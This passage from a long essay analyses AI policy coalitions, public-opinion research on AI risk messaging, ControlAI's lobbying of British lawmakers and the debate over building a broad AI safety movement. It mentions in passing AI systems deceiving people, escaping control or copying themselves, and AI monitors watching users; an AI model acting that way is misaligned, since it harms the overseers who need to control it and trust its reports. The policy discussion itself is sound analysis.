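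| Incident reporting | Victims, and people who can learn from their cases | Gives early warning of deception or escape | Companies that fear lawsuits; privacy campaigners, if reports include conversations |
| Liability | Injured people who want compensation | Makes developers more careful, though not about disasters that would leave no courts | Developers, especially small ones and those who publish open models |
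| Cyber defence | Hospitals, businesses and households | Makes it harder for an AI system to break into computers or copy itself | Few people in principle; some would resent subsidies to AI vendors |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Children and parents | Little directly, though regulators gain experience | Chatbot companies; opponents of age checks; people who think extinction leaves no time for this |
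| Limits on open model weights | Possible victims of fraud, abusive images and hacking | Keeps the most dangerous models where someone can still withdraw them | Open-source developers, academics, small firms, and people who fear concentrated power |
| Data-centre moratoria | Residents worried about noise, water and electricity bills | Slow the growth of computing power, unless builders go elsewhere | AI and construction companies, their workers, and towns that want the tax revenue |
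| An international pause | Workers who need time to adapt | Gives safety research time to catch up | Developers, governments that distrust their rivals, and patients hoping for new treatments |

Audits, incident reporting and cyber defence are the most promising areas for agreement, because each directly helps both sides and mostly burdens companies. The details are harder to agree on. An auditor with three weeks can't search equally hard for racial bias and for hidden goals, so a law that mentions both may still favour whichever has a standard test.

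Child-safety rules are better suited to a trade. An AI safety group could support them because they are worth having for children's sake, but it would be misleading to present them as protection against extinction.

Campaigns against data centres bring together people who want different results. A resident who dislikes the noise is satisfied if the company builds in the next county, but that doesn't help someone who wants less computing power in the world. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, warns in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that if construction slowed and computing power ran short, companies might reserve it for their most profitable customers and so widen inequality.

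"Pause" could become a conflationary term as well. Barak lists six things that a pause might stop, from training larger models to running existing ones. Someone who has lost work to AI may want to stop its spread, while someone who fears superintelligence may care only about new models. A pause that covered only training would leave today's frauds and biased systems in place. Barak thinks it could also intensify competition, as companies rushed to win customers before it ended. It might also protect the leading laboratories from newcomers, he thinks, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty confirmed the position of countries that already had the bomb. He still wants governments to study how they could verify a pause and to keep it as an option.

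### Control versus distribution

Limits on open weights cause the deepest disagreement in the table because they raise the question of who should hold powerful AI. Barak describes a choice between control and distribution. Control means reserving the best models for governments and trusted organisations, restricting what people publish about AI research, and limiting open models. Distribution means giving many people access to strong models and requiring governments and companies to disclose how they use AI.

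Restricting access to AI protects against some disasters and makes others more likely. Suppose a new model could help someone design a virus. Limiting it to a few approved users would make an attack less likely. But if those users were a government and two companies, journalists, courts and opposition parties would have to oversee them with weaker AI tools. Barak worries that legislatures and courts are already slower than the executive to adopt AI, and so might fail to check a government that used it against political opponents.

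Barak generally prefers narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks to broad ones based on hypothetical risks. Barak expects AI to help cybersecurity defenders more than attackers in the long run, and thinks governments should put at least as much effort into distributing tools to defenders as into blocking attackers. Barak finds biological weapons harder to judge. Having models refuse dangerous questions gives people time, which they should use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks sooner and speed up vaccines. Barak thinks the press and the public need strong models too, to guard against a seizure of power.

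Barak thinks the most likely bad outcome is a "hot mess" of interacting failures, a form of accumulative risk to which excessive control contributes. In one version, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and withdraws new models from the public. Only laboratories and security agencies can use the best systems, rumours spread about what those systems can do, and China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

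This is a story about what could happen, and someone could write an equally plausible one in which a government acts too late and the next attack kills millions. Barak also works for a company that earns its money by distributing AI, though the essay is a personal one. Still, the scenario shows a real drawback of control that its supporters often leave out. Secrecy prevents outsiders from noticing when a model misbehaves and makes rival countries assume the worst.

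Barak also argues that if a model is reliable enough to do national-security work or train its own successor, its developer should be able to make it safe enough for the public. An obvious objection is that a laboratory can vet its staff, while some of a public service's millions of users will try to misuse the model. Barak accepts that the two settings differ but thinks failures are more likely to go unnoticed in a closed one. This is a good reason to let outsiders inspect closed systems, but it does not establish that the public should be able to use every model that passes a security agency's tests.

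Part of the conflict disappears if people distinguish using a model from having a copy of it. A company can let a billion people use a model on its own servers, watch for misuse, and switch off a feature that turns out to be dangerous. Barak suggests that a North Korean intelligence officer would hesitate to ask an American model for help if the request might expose the operation. If the officer had downloaded the model, nobody could monitor how he used it or take it back.

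But this arrangement leaves the company in charge. It can raise prices, change its rules or cut off a country. Research that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite supports open models as protection against such changes of strategy. Monitoring also requires reading users' conversations. Barak proposes that only AI monitors do this, with strict limits on what they may report and no human access. People who distrust the companies would still have to rely on them to run the monitors honestly.

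Neither community is united on how concentrated control of AI should be. The AI ethics community has reasons to fear both abusive images made with open models and the power of the firms that keep models closed. The AI safety community fears AI systems that nobody can recall, but also a small group of people using AI to take over. Barak notes with some surprise that AI 2040 Plan A, a detailed plan for a pause, would combine the pause with fully transparent research and wide access to AI, so even people who want to stop development need not want to concentrate control of AI.

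An incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons, is unlikely to help here because people's reasons determine whether they want a model open or closed. A temporary restriction is more promising. Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to a powerful model. People on both sides could support a similar delay for a specific danger if it had a fixed end date and someone other than the developer decided whether to extend it. They would still have to agree on who decides. People who fear governments would probably expect a security agency to extend the delay too readily, and people who fear the model would probably expect a panel of open-source developers to end it too soon.

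## Which messages move the public and lawmakers

Campaigners disagree about how to win people over to a coalition. Some want to start with mundane harms, such as job losses and harm to children, because people already care about those. Others think that people, especially politicians, respond to a plain warning about extinction if someone gives them one.

The evidence is easy to misread because people who are concerned about a harm may not be willing to act on it, and those who say they are willing may never act. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults in which 42 percent said they deliberately limited their AI use, largely because of privacy and security concerns. Limiting one's own use is an action, but politicians will not notice it because it is private.

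### What worries people

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance, but were more worried about particular effects. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52 percent worried that their child would befriend an AI, and 69 percent that their child would fall in love with one.

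Women and people on lower incomes worried more than average. Trippenbach and colleagues think many people see AI as one part of an economic and political system that already works against them. A former teacher in Lancashire said something similar in a focus group for *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." But some people who use AI a great deal are also acutely worried about its risks. Seismic thinks one such group, educated and politically active city-dwellers, is among the easiest for campaigners to mobilise.

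Estimates conflict on how many people fear loss of control over AI. Trippenbach and colleagues say the figure has held steady at around 60 percent in various polls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur who is new to AI safety, cites Seismic for a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Seismic conducted its five-country survey in a single month, so the fall probably comes from a comparison with someone else's poll, and a difference in question wording could account for much of it.

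*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an American study in which participants rated 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored well above the other 13. Misinformation and scams are mundane harms, but authoritarian control could become an existential catastrophe even without causing extinction. Political alignment made no significant difference to how concerned people were overall, which is encouraging for anyone who wants support from both parties.

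### Asking people to choose a message

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages directly to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw every message about three times, alongside different messages each time.

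Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children did about equally well, so wording mattered least for that theme. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

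Forcing people to choose prevents them from calling everything important, which is a common problem in surveys. But it produces only a ranking, so the extinction messages could have come last because nobody found them compelling, or because people found them compelling but preferred the others. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. One poorly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme.

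People are also poor judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said gentle, polite messages about climate change would motivate them. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people on Facebook, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues have not run a comparable field trial, so their results are evidence only about which messages Americans prefer. Their focus groups also give reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about the issue but rarely saw politics as the remedy, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

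The researchers are campaigners or work closely with them. Two work at the Seismic Foundation, one at the agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper looks for ways to mobilise the public. But they think the risk of extinction is real and say that warnings about it moved them, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings do badly.

### The British trial

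Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The researchers preregistered the trial, fixing their plan before they saw the data. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index and extinction scored 14, the lowest of the eleven harms tested.

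A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index scores each harm relative to the one that did best. If so, a score of 14 for extinction does not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act on it, and the index cannot show whether even the environmental text moved people very much. The index does rank the harms, but in a different order from other methods.

| Harm | Share concerned in polls | Rank in the American message test | Score in the British trial |
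|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | No comparable figure | Not tested | 100 |
| Job loss | 57% | First of six | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 60% | Not tested, though children came second | 38 |
| Extinction or loss of control | 36% or about 60%, depending on the account | Last of six | 14 |

People tend to mention job loss first when nobody prompts them, and it came first in the American test, but it had only a middling effect on British readers' willingness to act. In Seismic's survey, slightly more people worried about relationships than about jobs, yet the relationships message scored lower in the trial. These comparisons are rough because the countries and wording differ, but they suggest that a campaign should not choose its message from a list of the public's biggest worries. Extinction came last in both tests, which is the best evidence against leading with it.

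More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, which is much better evidence of action than a stated intention. But the total combines people who had read about different harms, so it doesn't show that environmental damage produced more signatures than extinction did. In the experiments with AI chatbots and petitions described earlier, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that drew the most signatures.

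Two of the trial's other findings may be more useful than the ranking. Anger, a feeling that the harm was close, and concern for other people predicted action, while fear and fatalism did not. This fits the advice in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) to move away from stories of inevitable harm. The trial also found that reading about AI in warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Weapons of mass destruction had also easily beaten existential risk in the American test. People may be ready to think about catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen.

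Social Change Lab also has a background in campaigning. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, says that its founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and that its director was head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam. The Climate Emergency Fund is among its donors. A team with years of practice in environmental campaigning might write a better text for participants about water and electricity than about superintelligence. That doesn't make the environmental result wrong, and preregistration limits how far researchers can steer a result afterwards. Repeating the trial with texts supplied by advocates of each cause would settle whether the team's background affected the result.

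### What people have actually done

The entrepreneur's essay finds the same pattern outside surveys. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, held in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states now oppose data centres, and opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. *Draining water and straining grids*, which Rebbani wrote for Greenpeace, describes similar resistance in India, Australia, Chile and Europe.

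Part of the gap comes from comparing different things. Signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march. A data centre also needs permission from a local body whose meetings residents can attend and whose members they can vote out, while superintelligence has no equivalent planning process. The data-centre campaigns may show that people act when they can change a nearby decision, so the target may matter as much as the harm. Most of these campaigners are defending their water supply and electricity bills, and it is unclear whether they would support a rule on how companies test advanced models.

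*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that campaigns on narrow harms can still lead to broad safeguards. Its main example is the British teenager Molly Russell, whose father campaigned after her death about the harmful content Instagram had shown her. Public attention moved from the content itself to how companies design their products, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. The government has since extended the law to AI chatbots, after people used one, Grok, to make sexual images of real people. The law has also survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures.

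So far the Act has expanded to cover more harms to internet users, but not loss of control. The essay accepts that this larger step remains unproven, and argues that safer products for children would be worth having anyway. That is true, but it is an argument for child safety, and someone who cares mainly about extinction would want to know how likely the larger step is.

Campaigners can also give a single case too much credit. San Francisco banned facial recognition in May 2019, before the January 2020 wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. Yet a 2025 opinion piece from Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence claimed that activists who rallied around his arrest forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology.

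### Why warnings of extinction might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death and cling to their existing beliefs when reminded. They underestimate exponential growth, so stories about AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. And they engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives, and an AI takeover isn't one of them. By contrast, any parent can imagine losing a child. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

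The message test ranked messages but did not test any of these explanations, and other evidence fits them poorly. If people cared mainly about what affects them personally, they should worry about themselves more than about society, but only 2.4 percent of the participants in Travis M.'s study did. When an earlier survey asked people why they rejected the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, many gave a direct reason. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes replies such as "It's not nuclear war bad". These people were not avoiding the subject of death, since they ranked several ways in which millions might die and thought AI was a less likely one.

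Better arguments will not help campaigners if people can't bear to hear about extinction, but evidence might help if people simply doubt that AI could cause it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a 2023 experiment that suggests doubt is the obstacle. Stories in the experiment raised concern, particularly when they showed the danger through individual people. Hoes and Gilardi found that even five short headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause an existential disaster.

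Longer exposure to the arguments can change views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. Sixty percent of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while a fifth of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

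These people chose to attend an event about the end of the world, so they were unlikely to avoid the topic. There was no control group, and the second survey, taken the same day, measured belief rather than action and can't show whether the effect lasted. Even so, the result counts against the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the public "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message. At least some newcomers can engage with it if they get a whole evening and a chance to ask questions.

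Some AI safety groups are now trying to reach many such newcomers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the groups were signing up online content creators to warn of extinction, because they believed the pace of AI development had made the public more receptive.

### ControlAI and the British Parliament

The best evidence for speaking directly about extinction risk comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. In December 2024 it began emailing British politicians who had never heard of it to ask for meetings. Its staff explained the risk in person, then asked each politician to sign a public statement. Early in 2026 ControlAI said it had briefed over 150 lawmakers in little more than a year and won the support of 112.

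Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, describes campaigning as four steps: get people's attention, inform them, persuade them, and get them to act. Alfour considers persuasion the easiest, because politicians do not want to die either. In Alfour's experience, most have never heard of superintelligence, the risk of extinction or what it would take to prevent it. Before the campaign, several policy experts had advised ControlAI to stick to current issues because politicians would not be receptive to these topics, but Alfour thinks the results proved them wrong.

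Alfour draws a much harsher conclusion from this, arguing that for ten years the AI safety community has kept finding respectable things to do instead of telling the public and politicians what it believes. Engineers join the safety team of an AI company or test models for an evaluation organisation. Policy specialists join think tanks that almost never mention extinction to officials, and donors fund all of these. Each choice is defensible, but Alfour attributes the overall pattern to unease about sounding extreme and to friendships and financial ties with AI companies.

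Some of Alfour's account is plausible, and it agrees with Jacob Coxon's complaint about insiders who choose their words to sound sensible. But it is too convenient as an explanation of other people's choices. Someone may test models because they think testing reduces the risk, yet Alfour treats their work as a symptom whether or not it succeeds. He calls such testing a distraction, but a critic on the same forum pointed out that the Welsh MP Ben Lake, one of the few signatories to have spoken at length about superintelligence, relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

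The same critic doubted that the signatures meant much. By the critic's count, only 35 of the 112 were members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The rest sat in the unelected House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic then picked five of the MPs and searched for what they had said about AI. Apart from Lake's speech, the critic found either nothing or comments about deepfakes, sexual images made with Grok, or data centres. A motion in February about chatbots that endanger children had attracted 33 MPs, almost as many as ControlAI had.

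Alfour replied that the critic had ignored the 150 briefings and the two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. The critic answered that the Lords debate several subjects every working day. But the head of a French group that does similar work was impressed by the two debates, and another reader called winning over 112 lawmakers a very big achievement at a stage when convincing even one is hard.

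The wording of the statement supports the sceptics. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. An MP can sign this without believing that AI might kill everyone. Signing also carries little political risk, whereas voting for a law that would cost a large industry money might be very risky.

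In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on possible causes, including superintelligence. Proposing it was a more serious commitment than a signature, because the amendment specifies a power and who would hold it. ControlAI helped to draft it and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

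### How good is 125 signatures?

By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories. lgonza and a co-writer compared its campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. They disclose that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, to which they both belong, and that they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft. They also chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which made the comparison harder for ControlAI.

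The comparison depends on who is counted. Of the 125, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two chambers, so about 46 were MPs. Three of the other campaigns published figures for MPs, so they can be compared on the same basis.

| Campaign | What MPs were supporting | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A motion for a binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
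| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | 1 year | 87 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| ControlAI | A statement on AI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |

On this count ControlAI was as fast as Zero Hour and well behind the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, but it had a much harder start than any of them. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge began when 61 percent of the public already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask had the support of over 100 organisations and some 200,000 letter-writers. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, and hardly any politician in the world had signed anything about extinction by AI.

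The other five campaigns are hard to compare. A network of Conservative environmentalists asked MPs only to endorse broad principles, a group opposed to climate targets consisted of MPs who wrote to newspapers, and an anti-poverty charity counted memberships of parliamentary groups over 40 years. The remaining two collected pledges from local councillors and ordinary voters. lgonza also rates the commitment ControlAI requested as high, the same as Zero Hour's, which seems generous because Zero Hour asked politicians to back a particular bill.

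ControlAI has shown that a small team can get a fair number of politicians to put their names to a warning about extinction, at low cost and about as quickly as a good campaign normally does. That does not show it can change the law. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act within three and a half years. ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers and peers, who do not decide government policy, while ministers held at least 530 meetings with AI companies and their allies over about the same period.

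### Do the two bodies of evidence conflict?

Extinction messages may work on lawmakers and fail with the public, but differences in time and conversation might explain the studies' results equally well. The Americans in the message test read a sentence and compared it with three others. The politicians met someone who knew the subject, could answer objections and had a specific request. A long event about extinction also moved the people at Harvard, who were not lawmakers.

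The measures also differ. Extinction came last in a ranking, whereas ControlAI reports an absolute number. About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That is a good rate, but nobody knows what it would have been if the same staff had spent the same half-hour on child safety. It also leaves out everyone who ignored the email. Campaigners could cheaply test the two messages by dividing politicians at random, offering one group a briefing on extinction and the other a briefing on chatbots and children, and counting who accepts, who signs and who later votes for related legislation.

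The two sides do contradict each other on whether to start with the public or with politicians. Trippenbach and colleagues think that without large-scale public pressure, policy will probably favour the industry, and that campaigning on mundane harms is the way to create that pressure. Alfour thinks that campaigners should inform politicians first. ControlAI's own figures support Alfour's view for the early stage of a campaign. Its British supporters sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures, while some 160 meetings produced most of the rest. But informed politicians will give a signature without public pressure. When a bill threatens to cost companies money, politicians will also want to know how many voters care, and the evidence about jobs, children and data centres becomes more relevant.

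A campaign could brief politicians on extinction while talking to voters about harms to their children. That would be efficient, but the voters might not know what they are supporting.

### Is it deceptive to campaign on a mundane harm?

There is a case that it is deceptive to campaign on one harm when your main fear is another. A campaigner who fears extinction might ask parents to support a law because chatbots hurt children. The parents would naturally assume that this is the campaigner's main reason. Some would look harder at the law, or refuse to support it, if they knew its real purpose was to slow down AI. The campaigner knows this and keeps quiet, and so wins their support through a false belief, even if every sentence in the campaign leaflet is true.

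This goes too far if it means that people must always announce their strongest motive. Members of an alliance often support the same measure for different reasons. A doctor who campaigns for clean air out of concern for asthma doesn't deceive a neighbour who dislikes the smell, and it is normal to choose which true reason to give first. A campaign is deceptive when the stated reason would not persuade the campaigner. A fair test is whether the campaigner would still support the measure, despite its drawbacks, if extinction were impossible.

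ControlAI has itself faced this accusation. Before it turned to superintelligence, it ran several short campaigns, including one for strict rules on deepfakes. On its campaign page, ControlAI warned that anyone with internet access could make a deepfake of someone from a single photograph or ten seconds of recorded speech, and that people used deepfakes for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse. During the argument about Alfour's charge, a second critic from the AI safety community called the campaign misleading, saying it exaggerated the problem and cherry-picked statistics. The critic guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith to slow AI down, and thought that, if not for existential risk, heavily regulating AI to stop deepfakes would plainly do more harm than good.

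Alfour denied that the campaign misled anyone. The page was for the general public, a separate report contained the full argument, and the page's claims were accurate, since deepfakes do make fraud easier and anyone can become a victim. Most people find sexual deepfakes abhorrent and would want action on them whether or not AI might also cause extinction. Alfour mostly answered the accusation of bad faith with questions, asking the critic which passages overstated the danger and what the case against regulation was.

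Judging by the exchange, Alfour has the stronger case about the page's content, because the critic named no false claim. Motive is harder to settle. The campaign passes the test if ControlAI's staff thought deepfakes alone justified strict rules, even if they feared something else more, but not if they thought the rules were justified only because they would also slow AI. Alfour has said that the early campaigns, which covered extinction among many other subjects, were partly a way to get funding started. That is an ordinary reason for a young organisation to choose a topic, but it won't reassure a sceptic.

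It is also awkward for Alfour's wider view that people working on AI policy who believe in extinction risk are dishonest unless they make that belief very clear. The first critic, who doubted the signatures, partly agreed, saying that a focus on current issues often leads people to scaremonger dishonestly, and was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes. They differ over silence about extinction. Alfour objects that a report on AI trends by Britain's AI Security Institute does not mention extinction, although many of its staff worry about it. But readers of a government body's report expect its findings, not its employees' private fears, so leaving those fears out need not mislead anybody.

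We can judge the strategy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilise people around everyday concerns to create demand for measures against AI's larger risks, but a worried parent who sees only an advertisement does not know this. Mandatory incident reporting would address the parent's concern if the law required reports to cover harm to children. A limit on the computing power used to train new models would not change how today's chatbots talk to children, so a campaign that presented it as child protection would be deceiving the people it recruited.

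Hiding a campaign's aims is also risky in practice, because many people in the AI ethics community already suspect that the AI safety community takes up mundane harms to recruit for its own cause, and one exposed campaign would confirm it. An organisation can reduce this risk by stating all its aims on its website and answering truthfully when a parent or a politician asks what else it wants, though it would lose some supporters. ControlAI's statement, for example, uses the word "extinction" in its first sentence, so the politicians who signed it could see that concern.

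## Whether to build a broad movement or keep a narrow focus

Campaigners who win people over still have to decide how to organise them. They could bring parents, artists, union members and people who live near data centres into one large movement, or leave existential risk to a small number of experts who would work with other groups one bill at a time. The AI safety community has argued about this since at least 2025. Several broad coalitions have formed since then, so both sides can now cite examples.

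### The case for breadth

In March 2026 a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, and some of their signs made sense only to insiders. The next month, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, people on Reddit and Instagram cheered. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published that April, suggests that the attack and the applause were foreseeable, because the AI safety community had sounded the alarm before building a coalition that could turn public anger into political action. The essay and the organisers it quotes argue roughly as follows:

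1. AI companies have more money and influence than their critics, so the critics need large numbers of voters, customers and workers on their side.
2. The people who will fight hardest are those whom AI already affects, such as graduates who cannot find work, women humiliated by sexual deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi.
3. Few of these people belong to the AI safety community or worry mainly about extinction.
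4. Congress will pass laws on AI one way or another, and the groups that organise will shape them.

Existential risk will therefore reach the agenda only as one concern in a wider alliance.

Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, says that AI safety will never match the industry's power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." McCoy sees lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of the same problem, which is that a group of investors and executives answer to nobody. In McCoy's view, people worried about extinction are fighting that problem too.

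John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, mainly fears extinction but thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination." The essay gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman wants the movement to recruit people with any of these worries.

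The premise about money looked stronger in April than it does now. Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), had reported raising more than $75 million. But in *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $44.4 million of spending by AI safety and populist super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections, against $27.9 million by their pro-industry opponents. Two of the populist groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Gage's totals cover only super PACs that focus on AI, so they leave out lobbying, where the industry is probably much stronger. They may also miss some election spending, since one pro-industry group had planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans. Still, the AI safety community can evidently compete in an election without a mass movement.

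The second premise holds for people who live near data centres but is doubtful for people worried about work. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries on political messages about AI's economic effects. The messages changed people's policy preferences, as intended, but made people less likely to take part in political action, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to build a movement on fear of unemployment. The messages also reduced support for the most extreme petitions, so such a campaign might at least polarise people less than its critics expect.

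The fourth premise gets some support from what happened to earlier work behind the scenes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists successes such as President Biden's 2023 executive order and the safety testing rules in the EU's AI Act. But a rule has few people to defend it when most voters haven't heard of it. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of the Act.

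### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025 the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, advised donors and established organisations to keep well away from such efforts. Leicht does not mind people joining the debate of their own accord, but objects to the AI safety community recruiting and organising them. The argument has five steps:

1. A movement needs a simple demand that stays the same, but useful AI safety policy keeps changing because the technology does.
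2. A movement needs to see whether it is winning, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.
3. With no stable demand and no visible success, the movement drifts, and more popular causes take it over.
4. Once AI safety donors organise public support, politicians will suspect that all such support is manufactured.
5. The movement's most extreme members will discredit the experts.

On the first step, Leicht points out that if a movement had been founded to demand a pause at GPT-4's level, its demand would be unworkable today. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union could unite people with very different motives because it wanted one thing, and the UK Independence Party did poorly in the years after the referendum. But Nigel Farage, who had led the party, later gathered many of the same voters behind a new one that campaigned on immigration. The Future of Life Institute likewise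 asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both texts. So movements can change their demands, but in these cases the demands grew broader or bigger instead of more precise. That would not reassure Leicht, who thinks AI safety depends on getting the details right.

The second step is stronger. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could count deaths and see what still needed doing. There is no such count for extinction, and an apparent victory may do harm. If public pressure stops a company from releasing its best model, the company may keep using it internally, where outsiders cannot study it. But a think tank cannot see the risk of extinction fall either, so everyone working on the problem has this difficulty. The only difference may be that experts more readily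 accept an indirect measure, such as whether outside auditors can examine a model before its developer starts using it.

### Would other causes take over?

The third step is capture, in which the aims of the people who join a movement displace its original aim. Leicht expects people who are hostile to technology companies, or worried about bias, inequality or the environment, to set the direction of any large AI movement, because they are more numerous and have simpler demands. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people who understand the situation poorly would overwhelm the AI safety side of such an alliance. Nguyen gave the example of data centres' water use, where the two sides cannot agree even on the facts.

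Populist organisers use a strategy much like Sherman's but have a different goal. According to Gage's September edition, they see surveillance, deepfakes and job loss as legitimate concerns and also as a way to recruit people for demands about wealth and power. A parent who joins out of concern about chatbots could therefore end up campaigning for higher taxes on AI companies instead of limits on superintelligence.

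Advocates of breadth often cite the climate movement, which brought together people worried about traffic fumes and people worried about the planet. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab explains that this worked because climate groups share the goal of slowing and reversing warming, even when they disagree about methods. Screenwriters on strike, residents fighting a data centre and researchers studying superintelligence have no such shared goal. Rogers thinks they might find one if they met regularly, but is unsure. On this point, the climate example supports Leicht's argument at least as much as the organisers'.

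*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes opposition to concentrated power as one possible shared goal and urges campaigners to look for allies in unions, churches and town halls. This goal would suit McCoy and the many AI safety leaders who want more work on preventing takeover by humans. It would not suit someone who mainly fears a misaligned system, since a hundred small companies could build one just as three large companies could.

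The organisers' best reply is that campaigners on existential risk have little to lose by joining a broad coalition. The issue already comes last when pollsters ask people to rank their concerns about AI, so a minor place in a powerful coalition could be better than a prominent place in a weak one. This is right if the issue would otherwise be ignored. But the state laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois all deal with catastrophic risk, and they were not written by a mass movement.

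PauseAI US tries to prevent capture through its membership rules. Anyone may join for any reason, as long as they support the group's proposed solutions. This protects the demand for a pause, but it turns away people who do not care about a pause and want AI companies to pay artists or stay out of their town.

### Does organised support look manufactured?

Leicht's fourth step relies on the Senate's 2025 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. In Leicht's account, senators opposed the moratorium because they believed that ordinary voters did. Had AI safety donors spent the previous year organising populists on the right, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the phone calls senators received to those donors and told senators to ignore them. Senior officials were already watching where AI safety money went. Opponents do make this kind of accusation, as when the investor Marc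 Andreessen dismissed efforts to publicise AI risks as "propaganda" fuelled by "unaccountable dark money."

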